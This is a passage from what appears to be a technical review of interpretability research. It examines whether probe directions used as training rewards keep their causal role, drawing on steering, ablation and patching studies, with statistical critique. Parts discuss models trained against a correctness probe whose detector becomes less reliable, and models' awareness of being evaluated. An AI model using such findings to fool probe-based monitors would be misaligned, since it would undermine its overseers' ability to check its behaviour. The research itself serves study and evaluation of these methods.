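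Training on a detector often makes the detector less reliable, and here the reason seems to be style. The probe had learned from answers in which a tidy, step-by-step style correlated with correctness. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven markers of this style in each piece of reasoning, such as "let me", "step by step", numbered steps and phrases like "this works". The outcome-trained model used 2.0 markers on average and run B used 4.3. Every answer from run B had at least three, compared with 15% of answers from the outcome-trained model. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, run B answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which uses each number once but equals 84.

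The correlation between the marker count and correctness was 0.32 in the outcome-trained model and 0.03 in run B. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because run B used the style everywhere and was almost always wrong, which leaves little variation to correlate. A more direct check would be to rewrite wrong answers with and without the markers and see whether the probe's score changes. The style alone can't explain the score, since run A reached the same score by writing many answers to each problem, while run B settled on one. The steering test used run A, so the marker counts are weak evidence about the steered model.

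### The steering results

In the steering test, Yeung and Ramaswamy gave the model a problem and reasoning up to the closing marker, added a vector at that marker, and let the model write its answer. The vector pointed either along the probe's direction or in a random direction. Without steering, accuracy was 57.7% before the probe training and 23.7% after it.

| Strength | Before: probe | Before: random | Difference | After: probe | After: random | Difference |
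|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% | −7.2 | 25.3% | 21.1% | +4.1 |
| 1.0 | 59.8% | 57.7% | +2.1 | 25.3% | 17.0% | +8.3 |
| 2.0 | 51.5% | 54.6% | −3.1 | 17.5% | 22.7% | −5.2 |

They treat the differences measured before training, which run from −7 to +2 points, as the range to expect when a direction has no effect. The +8.3-point difference at strength 1.0 lies outside that range, so they conclude that training made the rewarded direction partly causal.

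They also steered the trained model along a second correctness direction that had not supplied the reward. This direction came from a probe on words the model uses to express confidence, such as "got it", and was almost perpendicular to the rewarded direction (cosine 0.04). At strength 1.0, its difference from random was −1.5 points. From this they infer that only the rewarded direction had gained an effect.

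### Is the difference larger than chance?

The range from −7 to +2 comes from three measurements, each with a standard error of about 7 points. If no direction had any effect and all measurements were equally noisy, a fourth measurement would fall outside the range of the first three half the time.

The standard error of a difference between two independent accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ prefixes, is

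$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 97 prefixes in each arm, the standard error of the +8.3 is 5.8 points, so the effect is about 1.4 standard errors from zero. Testing whether training changed the direction's effect requires comparing the +8.3 with the +2.1 from before training. The difference is 6.2 points with a standard error of 9.2, which gives a 95% interval from about −12 to +24. The data are compatible with a large gain, no change, or a sizeable loss.

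The sample size $n$ is uncertain. The accuracies before training all correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 97, such as 58/97 = 59.8%. The accuracies of 25.3% and 17.0% after training do not, but they match 49/194 and 33/194, so the model may have written two answers for each prefix. If the two answers were independent, the standard error of the +8.3 would be 4.1 points, which puts it 2.0 standard errors from zero. If they always succeeded or failed together, the standard error would stay at 5.8 points. In both cases, the change between checkpoints is less than one standard error, because the test before training had only 97 answers per arm.

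Strength 1.0 also gave the most favorable result of the three strengths tested. If the direction had no effect and the three tests were independent, at least one result would be 2.0 or more standard errors from zero about 13% of the time, and 1.4 or more about 40% of the time. Averaged over all three strengths, the rewarded direction's advantage in the trained model is 2.4 points, with a standard error between 2.4 and 3.4.

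Most of the 8.3-point difference comes from the control: steering along the random direction lowered accuracy by 6.7 points relative to the unsteered model, while steering along the rewarded direction raised it by 1.6. In the test of the second correctness direction, on the same trained model and at the same strength, accuracy with a random direction was 25.8%. That is 8.8 points higher than in the first test, a gap larger than the 8.3-point effect itself. The prefixes may explain part of the gap, since unsteered accuracy was also 4 points higher in the second test. Testing several random directions on the same prefixes would have given a much steadier comparison.

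The second direction is a weak control too. Its effect differs from the rewarded direction's by 9.8 points, with a standard error of 6.0 to 8.5. Its AUROC was 0.70, within the range of 0.50 to 0.74 that Yeung and Ramaswamy report for random directions, so it may barely qualify as a correctness direction. They steered along it only after training, so it is unknown whether training changed its effect.

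The results also don't show that the direction had no effect before training. At strength 1.0, the interval before training runs from about −12 to +16 points, so the direction could already have had an effect of 8 points. If training had removed an effect of that size, this experiment would probably have missed that too.

### What the paired data could add

These standard errors treat the two arms as separate samples, although both presumably used the same prefixes. A prefix whose reasoning already contains the right equation may lead to a correct answer under either push, and a hopeless one to a wrong answer under either. Such prefixes say nothing about the difference between the directions. With one answer per prefix, if $b$ prefixes succeed only with the rewarded direction and $c$ only with the random one, the standard error of the difference is

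$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

A difference of 8.3 points is about 8 prefixes in 97. With $b = 10$ and $c = 2$, the standard error would be only 3.5 points, and under an exact test a split this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With $b = 20$ and $c = 12$, the standard error would be 5.8 points, the same as without pairing. The published percentages fit both cases, but a file with one row per prefix would show which is correct. Pairing helps less if the model samples its answers at random, because a prefix can succeed once and fail the next time even without steering.

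Pairing also addresses the doubt about whether the sample size is 97 or 194. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), a study of correctness probes in a model that runs its layers several times per token, computes confidence intervals by resampling questions instead of answers and uses the same resampled questions for both arms. On Countdown, this method would keep both answers to a prefix together and count them as two observations only to the extent that they differ. The comparison between checkpoints could be paired by problem, but not by prefix if each model wrote its own reasoning.

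### What a correctness direction should change

Accuracy may be the wrong thing to measure, even with a larger sample. A correctness direction might record the model's assessment of an equation it has found. If so, raising that assessment would make the model more confident without fixing the arithmetic. The model would probably stop searching, say that the equation works, or answer when it would otherwise have declined.

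Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, found this kind of effect on the same task with a larger model, Qwen2.5-3B. Their model tries one equation after another and labels each attempt either "this works" or "not" followed by the target. A probe just before the label was usually over 90% accurate. Adding the probe's vectors there could make the model announce a solution when it had none, or reject one that was right. They give examples of this but no success rate. In a test on 300 correct solutions, they switched off three attention heads that help compare an attempt with the target, and the model almost always failed to recognize its solution and kept searching.

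In that experiment, the push came while the model was still judging its attempt, whereas Yeung and Ramaswamy pushed after the reasoning had ended. A probe at that later point has an AUROC of 0.98, which suggests that the outcome is nearly settled and a push can do little to change accuracy. A push is more likely to have an effect earlier, when the model decides whether to accept an equation.

Declining to answer is another suitable outcome to measure. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with an extra option for declining. They built a confidence direction by subtracting the average activation for less confident answers from the average for more confident ones. They used only correct answers, so the direction could not simply separate right from wrong. Steering toward confidence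 made the model decline less often, and steering away made it decline more often.

The added vectors in that study were 1.5 to 6% as long as a typical activation. In the Countdown test, a vector at strength 1.0 is as long as the average activation. That would be a dose of about 70 in the running honesty example, so even a clear effect would be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

A correctness direction won't necessarily control whether the model commits to an answer, either. In Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, models answered a question, rated their confidence, and later chose whether to submit or withhold the answer. Their stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted correctness. In the two Gemma models Kumaran examined, the components for the later choice and for correctness were roughly perpendicular.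 A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers could therefore miss the direction that governs commitment. If steering along the correctness direction changed neither accuracy nor commitment, that would be better evidence that the model makes little use of it than a test of either one alone.

Accuracy is a reasonable measure of steering's effect on some tasks. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report that steering along a correctness direction shifted Qwen2-7B's hallucination rate by 9.1 points on questions that invite common misconceptions. The model may have encountered both the true answer and the popular false one, so steering could change which one it gives. In multi-step reasoning, the model has no ready alternative answer to switch to. Kirin could predict from the first 48 tokens of reasoning whether an answer to a logic puzzle would be right (AUROC 0.76),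 but steering along probe directions did not produce better answers. The choice of direction may contribute to such failures. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe is almost never the best direction for steering. A second test could steer the Countdown model along the difference between average correct and incorrect activations, which would show whether it responds to any correctness direction.

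Baseline accuracy fell from 58% to 24% over training, which makes the result after training even harder to interpret. Run A had learned to write many answers per problem, so a push could change its accuracy by changing how many answers it writes or which one counts. The different baselines also distort a comparison in percentage points. In log-odds, the change between checkpoints is still only about one standard error.

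In another run, Yeung and Ramaswamy trained a model better suited to the test. They multiplied the probe's score by the verifier's, so a wrong answer could earn at most 0.1. This model got 61.1% of its first answers right, compared with 58.3% for the outcome-trained model. Steering it would show what rewarding the direction does in a model that can still solve the task. Training the outcome-trained model for 100 more steps on the verifier alone would provide the control checkpoint that run A lacks.

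### Causal checks in three related studies

Few studies that use internal readouts as rewards or penalties steer the model both before and after training. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, did not steer or ablate. They had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments and scored the replies with a linear probe for toxicity. They then trained the model on pairs of replies to prefer the lowest-scoring reply over the highest-scoring one. On 100 new comments, the share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, compared with 11% when a text classifier chose the pairs. After training, the rewarded probe still had an AUROC of 0.977, and new probes fitted to the trained model reached 0.926. New probes reached only 0.770 on the model trained with the text classifier.

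They suggest that when pairs are chosen by probe score, training favors keeping the toxicity signal intact. This is a guess, because they ran each method only once, and even the fall from 23 to 14 toxic replies is only about 1.7 standard errors, ignoring pairing. In a second method, they trained the model on toxic text and penalized the probe's score directly, with gradients passing through the probe. This barely reduced toxic replies, from 38% without the penalty to 35% with it.

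The researchers acknowledge that these results can't show whether the model stopped processing toxic content or merely stopped writing it. Patching could help distinguish the two by giving the trained model the values along the probe's direction that accompanied toxic replies in the original model. If the patch produces toxic replies as readily in the trained model as in the original, the later layers still respond to the direction, and training has changed the values they receive. If the patch produces toxic replies only in the original, the direction has lost some of its causal role.

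*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a paper from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, studies Octo-Base, a network that chooses a simulated robot's movements. The researchers computed a reward from sparse autoencoder features that seemed to track progress and success. They used it only to pick the highest-scoring of several sampled movements, not to train the network. The robot then succeeded in one of four episodes, the same as when they picked movements at random or by random features. It succeeded in all four with the unmodified Octo-Base, and in three with their sampling procedure but no reward.

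With four episodes per condition, three successes in one and one in the other could easily come from the same underlying success rate. More importantly, the experiment chooses among movements without changing the activations, so it tests whether a high feature score predicts good movements, not whether the feature drives behavior. It also has no trained checkpoint, so it can't show whether the feature loses its causal role after training.

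The remaining study made a causal check, but only before training. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* (2026), the documentation for a published sparse autoencoder, compares three rewards for school-level math problems. The first run rewarded only correct final answers. The second added a small reward for activity in ten features that were more active on correct answers, minus activity in ten that were more active on wrong ones. The third instead added a reward for similarity to a raw direction, the difference between average activations for correct and wrong answers. After 100 steps, the models solved 74%, 76% and 65% of 100 test questions, respectively, up from 64% before training.

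The documentation presents the 11-point gap between the last two as its strongest evidence that a readout has to be split into sparse features before it can serve as a reward. The gap is about 1.7 standard errors if pairing is ignored, and each reward had only one run. The features also came from layer 18 and the raw direction from layer 13, so the choice of layer might explain a difference as well as the splitting does. A longer run with the feature reward reached 83% on 500 questions, but there was no matching run that rewarded only correct answers, which would have shown what the features contributed.

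The causal check steered the untrained model along the raw direction. On 100 questions, the best steering strength fixed 6 of the 11 answers the model had got wrong and spoiled 5 it had got right, a net gain of one. The check included no random direction for comparison, so the 6 repairs, cited in the documentation as a sign of a structured effect, could also have come from disturbing the model in any direction. Any disturbance makes the model write a somewhat different solution, and a second attempt at a hard question sometimes succeeds. If half of such attempts succeeded, 6 repairs out of 11 would be unremarkable.

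In a smaller test of 50 questions, steering against the direction lowered accuracy from 88% to 80%, and steering along it by the same amount lowered accuracy to 84%. The documentation presents the first result as confirmation that the direction is causal, but because accuracy fell both ways, the direction's role before training remains uncertain. None of the three trained models was tested with steering or ablation, so it is also unknown whether training with the raw-direction reward made the model depend on the direction, ignore it, or just write answers that score well on it.

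## How other post-training changes what a direction does

Few studies have rewarded a direction and then tested its effect on behavior, but many have tracked directions through ordinary post-training, which doesn't use an internal readout as a reward. Ordinary post-training can change which direction encodes a concept, how well a probe detects the concept, and how much the direction affects behavior. These changes are easy to confuse.

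### Rotation between checkpoints

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which have learned only to predict text. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation (fine-tuning on text from a stronger model). The safe and unsafe test prompts used the same alarming words, as in requests about killing a Python process and killing a person.

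The difference between the average unsafe and average safe activations rotated by 31 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models, but the AUROC of the old probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Distillation also rotated 38 control directions, built from labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How", by similar amounts. A rotation of about 30 degrees therefore seems normal for distillation and isn't specific to harmfulness.

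Geometry explains why a probe can survive this. In the running example, the honest and dishonest averages are 2 standard deviations apart along $v$. If the encoding rotates by an angle $\theta$ and the noise is the same in every direction, the old readout sees a separation of only $2\cos\theta$, and its AUROC is

$$\Phi(\sqrt{2}\,\cos\theta)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rotation of 35 degrees lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.88. Tsatsos's probes did better than this kind of calculation predicts. On the distilled models they kept 88 to 98% of the available separation, compared with a predicted 82 to 86%, perhaps because part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights.

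Interventions along the old direction can weaken more than the readout does. If the later layers adapt completely and read only the new direction, steering along $v$ has $\cos\theta$ of its former effect, and ablating $v$ has $\cos^2\theta$. Ablation loses more because only part of the difference between honest and dishonest activations lies along $v$, and the later layers read only part of that component.

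| Rotation | AUROC of the old readout | Remaining effect of steering along $v$ | Remaining effect of ablating $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.92 | 100% | 100% |
| 17° | 0.91 | 96% | 91% |
| 35° | 0.88 | 82% | 67% |
| 50° | 0.82 | 64% | 41% |
| 77° | 0.62 | 22% | 5% |

After a rotation of 35 degrees, ablating the original direction has a third less effect, although the model depends on the concept as much as before. Only the test along a refitted direction would show that this dependence is unchanged. The last two rows use the rotation from Fel and colleagues' frozen-copy run and the largest rotation from Li and colleagues' small transformers.

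Published angles can't be used directly in this table, because an angle depends on how each coordinate is scaled. Tsatsos divided every coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model. Without that step, the cosine in one model family ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 across subsets of the data, because a few very large coordinates dominated it. Steering and ablation usually act on the unscaled activations, so researchers who want to predict an intervention's effect also need the angle in unscaled coordinates.

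The old probes' cutoffs held up less well than their rankings. The probes flagged 29 to 42% of benign requests that sound dangerous when run on the base models, and 38 to 68% when run on the distilled ones. This resembles the shifted scores in Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles, where the AUROC also stayed high.

Reinforcement learning may rotate directions less than distillation does. In the reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos examined, activations for the same prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. But the 50-degree rotation in Fel and colleagues' experiment came from training on a reward, so the change isn't always small.

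### Three directions in one distilled model

In one of the models Tsatsos studied, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the harmfulness probe from the base model had an AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.908 on the base model itself, even though the harmfulness direction had rotated by 35 degrees. Tsatsos ran no causal test, but two other studies steered the same distilled model. They found that one direction had little effect and that another had gained an effect.

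Liu and Sreedhar (2026), in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, studied reasoning errors such as ignoring how common something is in the population. They trained a probe on activations from before the model starts its answer, then added the probe's direction continuously. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of biased answers rose from 31% to 69% as the coefficient went from +5 to −5, with no incoherent output. In the reasoning-distilled model, steering at four candidate layers, including the one where the probe worked best, produced only small fluctuations. Over the full sweep at one layer, the share of biased answers varied by 5 percentage points with no steady trend, although a linear probe could still detect the distinction.

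The concept seems to be readable from the direction in the distilled model without the direction controlling behavior. This doesn't show that distillation removed the control, because the distilled and instruction-tuned models both descend from the same base and neither was trained from the other. Distillation may have removed an effect that the base model had, or instruction tuning may have created the effect.

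Research on related biases provides some evidence for the second possibility. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, tested how easily a casual hint, a mislabeled example or a fake earlier answer makes a model abandon a correct answer. Base models were generally much less affected by these cues than instruction-tuned ones, and their activations carried weaker signals of the misleading cue. Gupta and colleagues conclude that alignment tuning largely shapes the directions through which these cues act. Steering the base Llama along the bias direction would help show which explanation is right in Liu and Sreedhar's case.

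The same coefficient could also amount to a weaker intervention in the distilled model. Liu and Sreedhar limit their conclusion to fixed, unit-scale steering and don't rule out an effect from calibrated or multi-layer interventions.

By contrast, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction that existed before distillation but affected backtracking (abandoning a line of reasoning to try another) only afterwards. They identified the direction using the activations of the base Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it makes the distilled model backtrack, but not the base model.

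Ward and colleagues interpret this to mean that fine-tuning repurposed an existing representation. Some of the difference could arise because the base model rarely backtracks. The same change in log-odds that raises a rate from 5% to 51% raises a rate of 0.01% to only 0.2%. Measuring the log-odds of backtracking in the base model would show whether fine-tuning created the connection between the direction and backtracking, or whether the connection already existed but rarely affected the output. In both cases, a direction with no visible effect before training can have a visible effect afterwards, so Yeung and Ramaswamy's explanation of the Countdown results is plausible, though their data don't establish it.

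### Evaluation awareness in OLMo-3

Researchers with every intermediate checkpoint can see at which training stage a direction changes. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this in the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-3 for a direction that separates tests from ordinary use. They built the direction from 16 prompt pairs that differ only in whether they suggest a real user or an evaluation.

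Most of the change in the readout happened during supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after pretraining. The direction rotated by about 44 degrees in the smaller model and 34 in the larger one, and the probe became more accurate. During preference training and then reasoning training, the direction rotated by less than 4 degrees and the probe's accuracy stayed roughly stable.

References to being tested also became more common in the models' answers after reasoning training. On prompts from an honesty benchmark, a judge model found at least a weak hint of such a reference in 0.5% of the smaller base model's answers and in 3.2% after the training. In the larger model, the share rose from 0.9% to 6.1%. But the probe's score on a prompt hardly predicted whether the answer would contain such a hint. The strongest rank correlation at any layer was at most 0.05 in the base models and about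 0.15 after reasoning training. Heidari and colleagues conclude that post-training strengthened the signal the probe detects more than it strengthened the link between that signal and the models' answers.

That comparison is difficult to make with these numbers. When only a small share $p$ of answers contains a hint, even a probe that ranks every such answer above all the others has a rank correlation of only

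$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

In the smaller model, this ceiling rises from 0.12 before post-training to 0.31 at the end. The correlation could therefore have risen largely because hints became more common, even if the probe got no better at detecting them. The link is still weak at the end, since random directions reached a correlation of 0.12 in the final 7B model.

In the smaller model, steering's largest effect on the judge's score grew with each training stage, reaching about 0.7 on a 0-to-3 scale. In the larger model, the base checkpoint responded most to steering. The response fell after supervised fine-tuning, stayed about the same after preference training, and partly recovered after reasoning training. The paper's abstract describes the effect as growing at every stage, which fits only the smaller model.

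These results provide little evidence about the direction's normal role. At the strongest setting common to all the checkpoints, the added vector was as long as an average activation. The random-direction controls also covered only the probe and the correlations, not the steering. Still, in the larger model, the direction stayed almost fixed and equally readable while the effect of steering along it changed.

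### Refusal that returns without its direction

The most direct evidence that training can restore a behavior without restoring its direction comes from Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* They removed a refusal direction from five instruction-tuned models by editing the weights, then trained the edited models further. For each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

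$$W' = W - v\,v^\top W$$

If $z$ is the matrix's input, the edited output is $Wz - v(v^\top Wz)$. This applies the earlier ablation formula to every output of the matrix. The edit removed the direction completely in three Llama models and partially in Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B, with a different strength at each layer.

The researchers trained one copy of each edited model by supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset. They trained another by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that score well under a model of human preferences. They then measured how often each model refused 100 harmful requests:

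| Model | Original | Direction removed | Removed, then supervised | Removed, then RLHF | Supervised, no removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

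Supervised fine-tuning brought back much of the refusal but hardly reversed the edit. Glass and colleagues compared the length of $v^\top W$, which measures how strongly a matrix can write along $v$, before and after training. Training restored an average of 1.0% of the lost length in these five runs and 0.4% over all 20 runs, which include RLHF and a second experiment on shorter answers.

Removing the direction from the original models nearly eliminated refusals, so refusal depended on it. After fine-tuning, the edited models refused more than half of the requests, even though fine-tuning had reversed almost none of the edit. Further training can therefore change whether a behavior needs a direction, so a finding that it does applies only to the checkpoint tested.

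It is less certain that the recovered refusals don't use $v$. The length of $v^\top W$ counts every weight equally, but the refusal signal may depend on only a few. Suppose $v^\top W$ has 4,096 entries of equal size and the refusal signal arrives through one of them. Restoring that entry would restore the whole signal along $v$ but only 1/64, or 1.6%, of the length. This is an extreme case, because a direction chosen for refusal probably draws on more than one typical weight. But training changed the weights along $v$ 2.9 times as much as along random directions.

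Glass and colleagues suspect that the direction no longer controls the recovered refusals, but they acknowledge that they didn't test this. Ablating $v$ again in the retrained models would test it. If the models still refused, their refusals would not need $v$. The suspicion is less certain for the two partially edited models, because later layers could have learned to respond more strongly to what remained of $v$. Refusal came closest to its original rate in these two models, but they also come from different families than the other three.

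Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF gave very different results, but Glass and colleagues don't compare the two methods because the datasets and settings also differed. About 0.1% of the supervised data consisted of explicit refusals, which the models learned to imitate. The RLHF runs used only prompts and a score for the model's own answers, so they contained no refusals to copy. The edited models also rarely refused, so RLHF had few refusals to reinforce. Supervised training lasted 1,024 steps and RLHF about 420. A fair comparison would need the same prompts and a similar amount of pressure toward refusal.

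The experiment is relevant to rewarded directions because it shows that a model can develop other ways to produce a behavior during fairly ordinary training. It doesn't show how often this happens when the original direction is still available, because the edit had blocked the direction and the models had to fit the refusal examples another way. A closer test would ablate $v$ in the models fine-tuned without the edit, which still refused 94% of requests. If ablation reduced their refusals less than it did before fine-tuning, training would have made refusal less dependent on the direction even though it was available.

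The training method may also affect what a direction does. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of training Llama, Gemma and Qwen models to refuse. Training on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision produced a distinct kind of internal refusal computation in all three model families. The model's architecture also affected how reliably steering could control refusal.

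### When the gain follows an existing direction

Training can also strengthen a behavior while its direction stays nearly the same. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* examines whether a model follows a supplied text that contradicts what it has memorized. The researchers estimated a direction for this behavior in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, then trained the model with nine recipes, including GRPO, supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

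DPO had the largest effect. On 137 questions, it raised the share of answers that followed the text from 47% to 76%. Steering the starting model raised the share to 58%, or 40% of DPO's gain. At the largest dose that passed the checks for side effects, steering produced 35% of the gain, improving 14 answers and making none worse.

The direction also moved little. Its cosine with directions estimated from the trained models was between 0.915 and 0.984. During a DPO run, it stayed within 15 degrees of its starting orientation, even as the rate of following the text on another test rose from 58% to 93% in the first fifth of training. In each model the researchers examined, at least seven of the eight attention heads with the most influence on this behavior were the same as in the starting model.

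*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* tested whether the trained models still depended on the direction by subtracting it. The DPO model then followed the text 42.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% after subtracting a random direction. For a model fine-tuned on conflicting texts, the rates were 26.7% and 67.2%. The paper interprets these results as evidence that the gains from training work through the direction.

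The subtraction shows that both models respond to the direction. In the model fine-tuned on conflicting texts, it lowered the rate by 40 points, although fine-tuning had raised the main measure by only about 6, so it must also have suppressed much of the behavior that existed before training. The subtracted vector was also about half as long as a typical activation, and in the DPO model, subtracting it increased the share of answers that clearly followed neither the text nor the memorized fact.

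The reported tests add the direction before training but subtract it afterwards, so they can't give the before-and-after difference $\Delta$. The GRPO runs don't provide $\Delta$ either, because they improved the rewarded answer scores but barely changed how often the models followed the text.

DPO doesn't always strengthen an existing pathway. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Andrew Lee and colleagues studied using DPO to make a model less toxic. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* summarizes their finding as showing that DPO bypassed the capabilities behind toxic text rather than removing them, so they could still be recovered.

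### A loss of causal role in monkeys

In a neuroscience experiment, Chowdhury and DeAngelis (2008) ran the same causal test on the same monkeys before and after training, which most of these studies do not do. They studied area MT, a part of the visual cortex whose neurons respond to motion and depth. Wallisch and Movshon (2008) describe the experiment in a commentary, *Structure and Function Come Unglued in the Visual Cortex*.

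The monkeys first learned a coarse depth task, judging whether a surface hidden in a cloud of moving dots was nearer or farther than the point they were looking at. Silencing MT with an injection of muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity, made them worse at this task. They then learned a fine depth task, judging whether a disk of dots was in front of or behind the ring around it. After this training, silencing MT impaired neither task. Recordings showed that learning the fine task had not changed how MT neurons responded.

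MT still carried information about depth, but the monkeys no longer needed MT for a task that had depended on it. Chowdhury and DeAngelis suggest that because MT's signals were unreliable for the fine task, the brain's decision areas switched to a better source and then used it for the coarse task too. In the two-coordinate example, this corresponds to moving weight from $a$ to $b$.

The injections show that MT was no longer necessary, but it may still have contributed. In the two-coordinate example with $w = 1$, $a$ contributes even though ablating it doesn't change the answer. An injection also silences everything in the affected tissue, so it is more like ablating a large part of a layer than ablating one direction.

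In a later study in people, Chang and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disturb different brain areas, looking for both the loss of one area's role after training and its replacement by another. According to the summary in *fMRI Activity in Posterior Parietal Cortex Relates to the Perceptual Use of Binocular Disparity*, pulses over the posterior parietal cortex affected performance on a coarse depth task before training on a fine one. After training, they no longer did, but pulses over LO, another visual area, now affected it. Liu and Pack (2017) reported in *The Contribution of Area MT to Visual Motion Perception Depends on Training* that training history also matters for motion, the function most closely associated with MT.

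The evidence for a switch is stronger when it includes an area that became important, because a null result alone could also come from a test that had stopped working. Researchers can look for the same pattern in a rewarded direction by ablating both the original direction and a candidate replacement at each checkpoint. If the causal role moved, ablating the original should affect behavior less after training, and ablating the replacement should affect it more.

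## Why steering or patching can work along a direction the model does not use

An intervention can change a model's answers through a direction that plays no part in its normal operation. Ablating an old direction and a candidate replacement can therefore locate a causal role only if the effects come from directions the model normally uses. After training, a false positive would hide the fact that the model had stopped using the rewarded direction, because patching or steering along it would still work.

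### A patch through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has three hidden units and returns its input $x$ unchanged:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x) \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

The unit $h_1$ copies the input $x$ but is disconnected, because its weight to the output is zero. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning that it is zero on every input but would change the output if its value changed. Only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output.

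The direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ is an equal mix of $h_1$ and $h_2$. A probe along $v$ recovers $x$ perfectly because $h_1$ holds it. Patching along $v$ from the input 5 into the input 1 adds $(2, 2, 0)$ to the hidden units, which go from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, the same as if the experimenter had patched $h_3$. Patching either $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone has no effect, because $h_1$ is disconnected from the output and $h_2$ is zero on both inputs. Patching along $v$ changes the output because the difference in $h_1$ sets the size of the edit, and part of that edit is added to $h_2$, which is connected to the output.

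Patching along $v$ can change the output even though the model does not use $v$ and the patched projection, which comes from a real input, stays within its natural range. Ablation can also change the output, since removing the projection turns $(x, 0, x)$ into $(x/2, -x/2, x)$ and the output falls from $x$ to 0.

This can hide a loss of dependence on $h_1$. Suppose $v$ is the rewarded direction and the output before training was $h_1 + 2h_2$. Training then moves the dependence on $h_1$ to $h_3$, which gives the network above. Patching 5 into 1 along $v$ raises the output by 6 before training and by 4 after it, and the effect of ablation also shrinks by a third. An experimenter would conclude that the direction had kept two thirds of its causal role, but patching $h_1$ alone would have shown the effect falling from 4 to 0.

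### Two checks on GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model chooses the right name partly based on which name came first. Earlier research had found that the layer 8 MLP contributes little to this. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless trained a direction in that MLP's hidden units using distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the answer as intended. They patched between pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of the names.

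The MLP turns 3,072 hidden units into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space can't affect anything later. Any direction therefore splits exactly into a connected part, which can affect the MLP's output, and a disconnected part. The table gives the percentage by which each patch lowered the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one. At 100%, the model favors neither name on average.

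| What the patch replaced | MLP hidden units | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part alone | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The first check patches only the connected part. In the MLP, this removes most of the effect, even though the disconnected part can't affect the output on its own. The second check compares how far natural inputs spread along each part. The disconnected part separates the two name orders much more clearly than the connected part does. The name order is therefore readable from the direction mainly because of the disconnected part, although the direction can affect the output only through the connected part.

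The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Every direction there is connected to something later, so Makelov and colleagues counted as connected only what three attention heads already known to copy the name could read. They recommend patching in the residual stream because everything earlier layers pass on at a token position goes through it, whereas a signal can bypass an MLP. Rewarded probes often read the residual stream, which is reassuring, but a probe on MLP units would need these checks.

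### Are such effects illusions?

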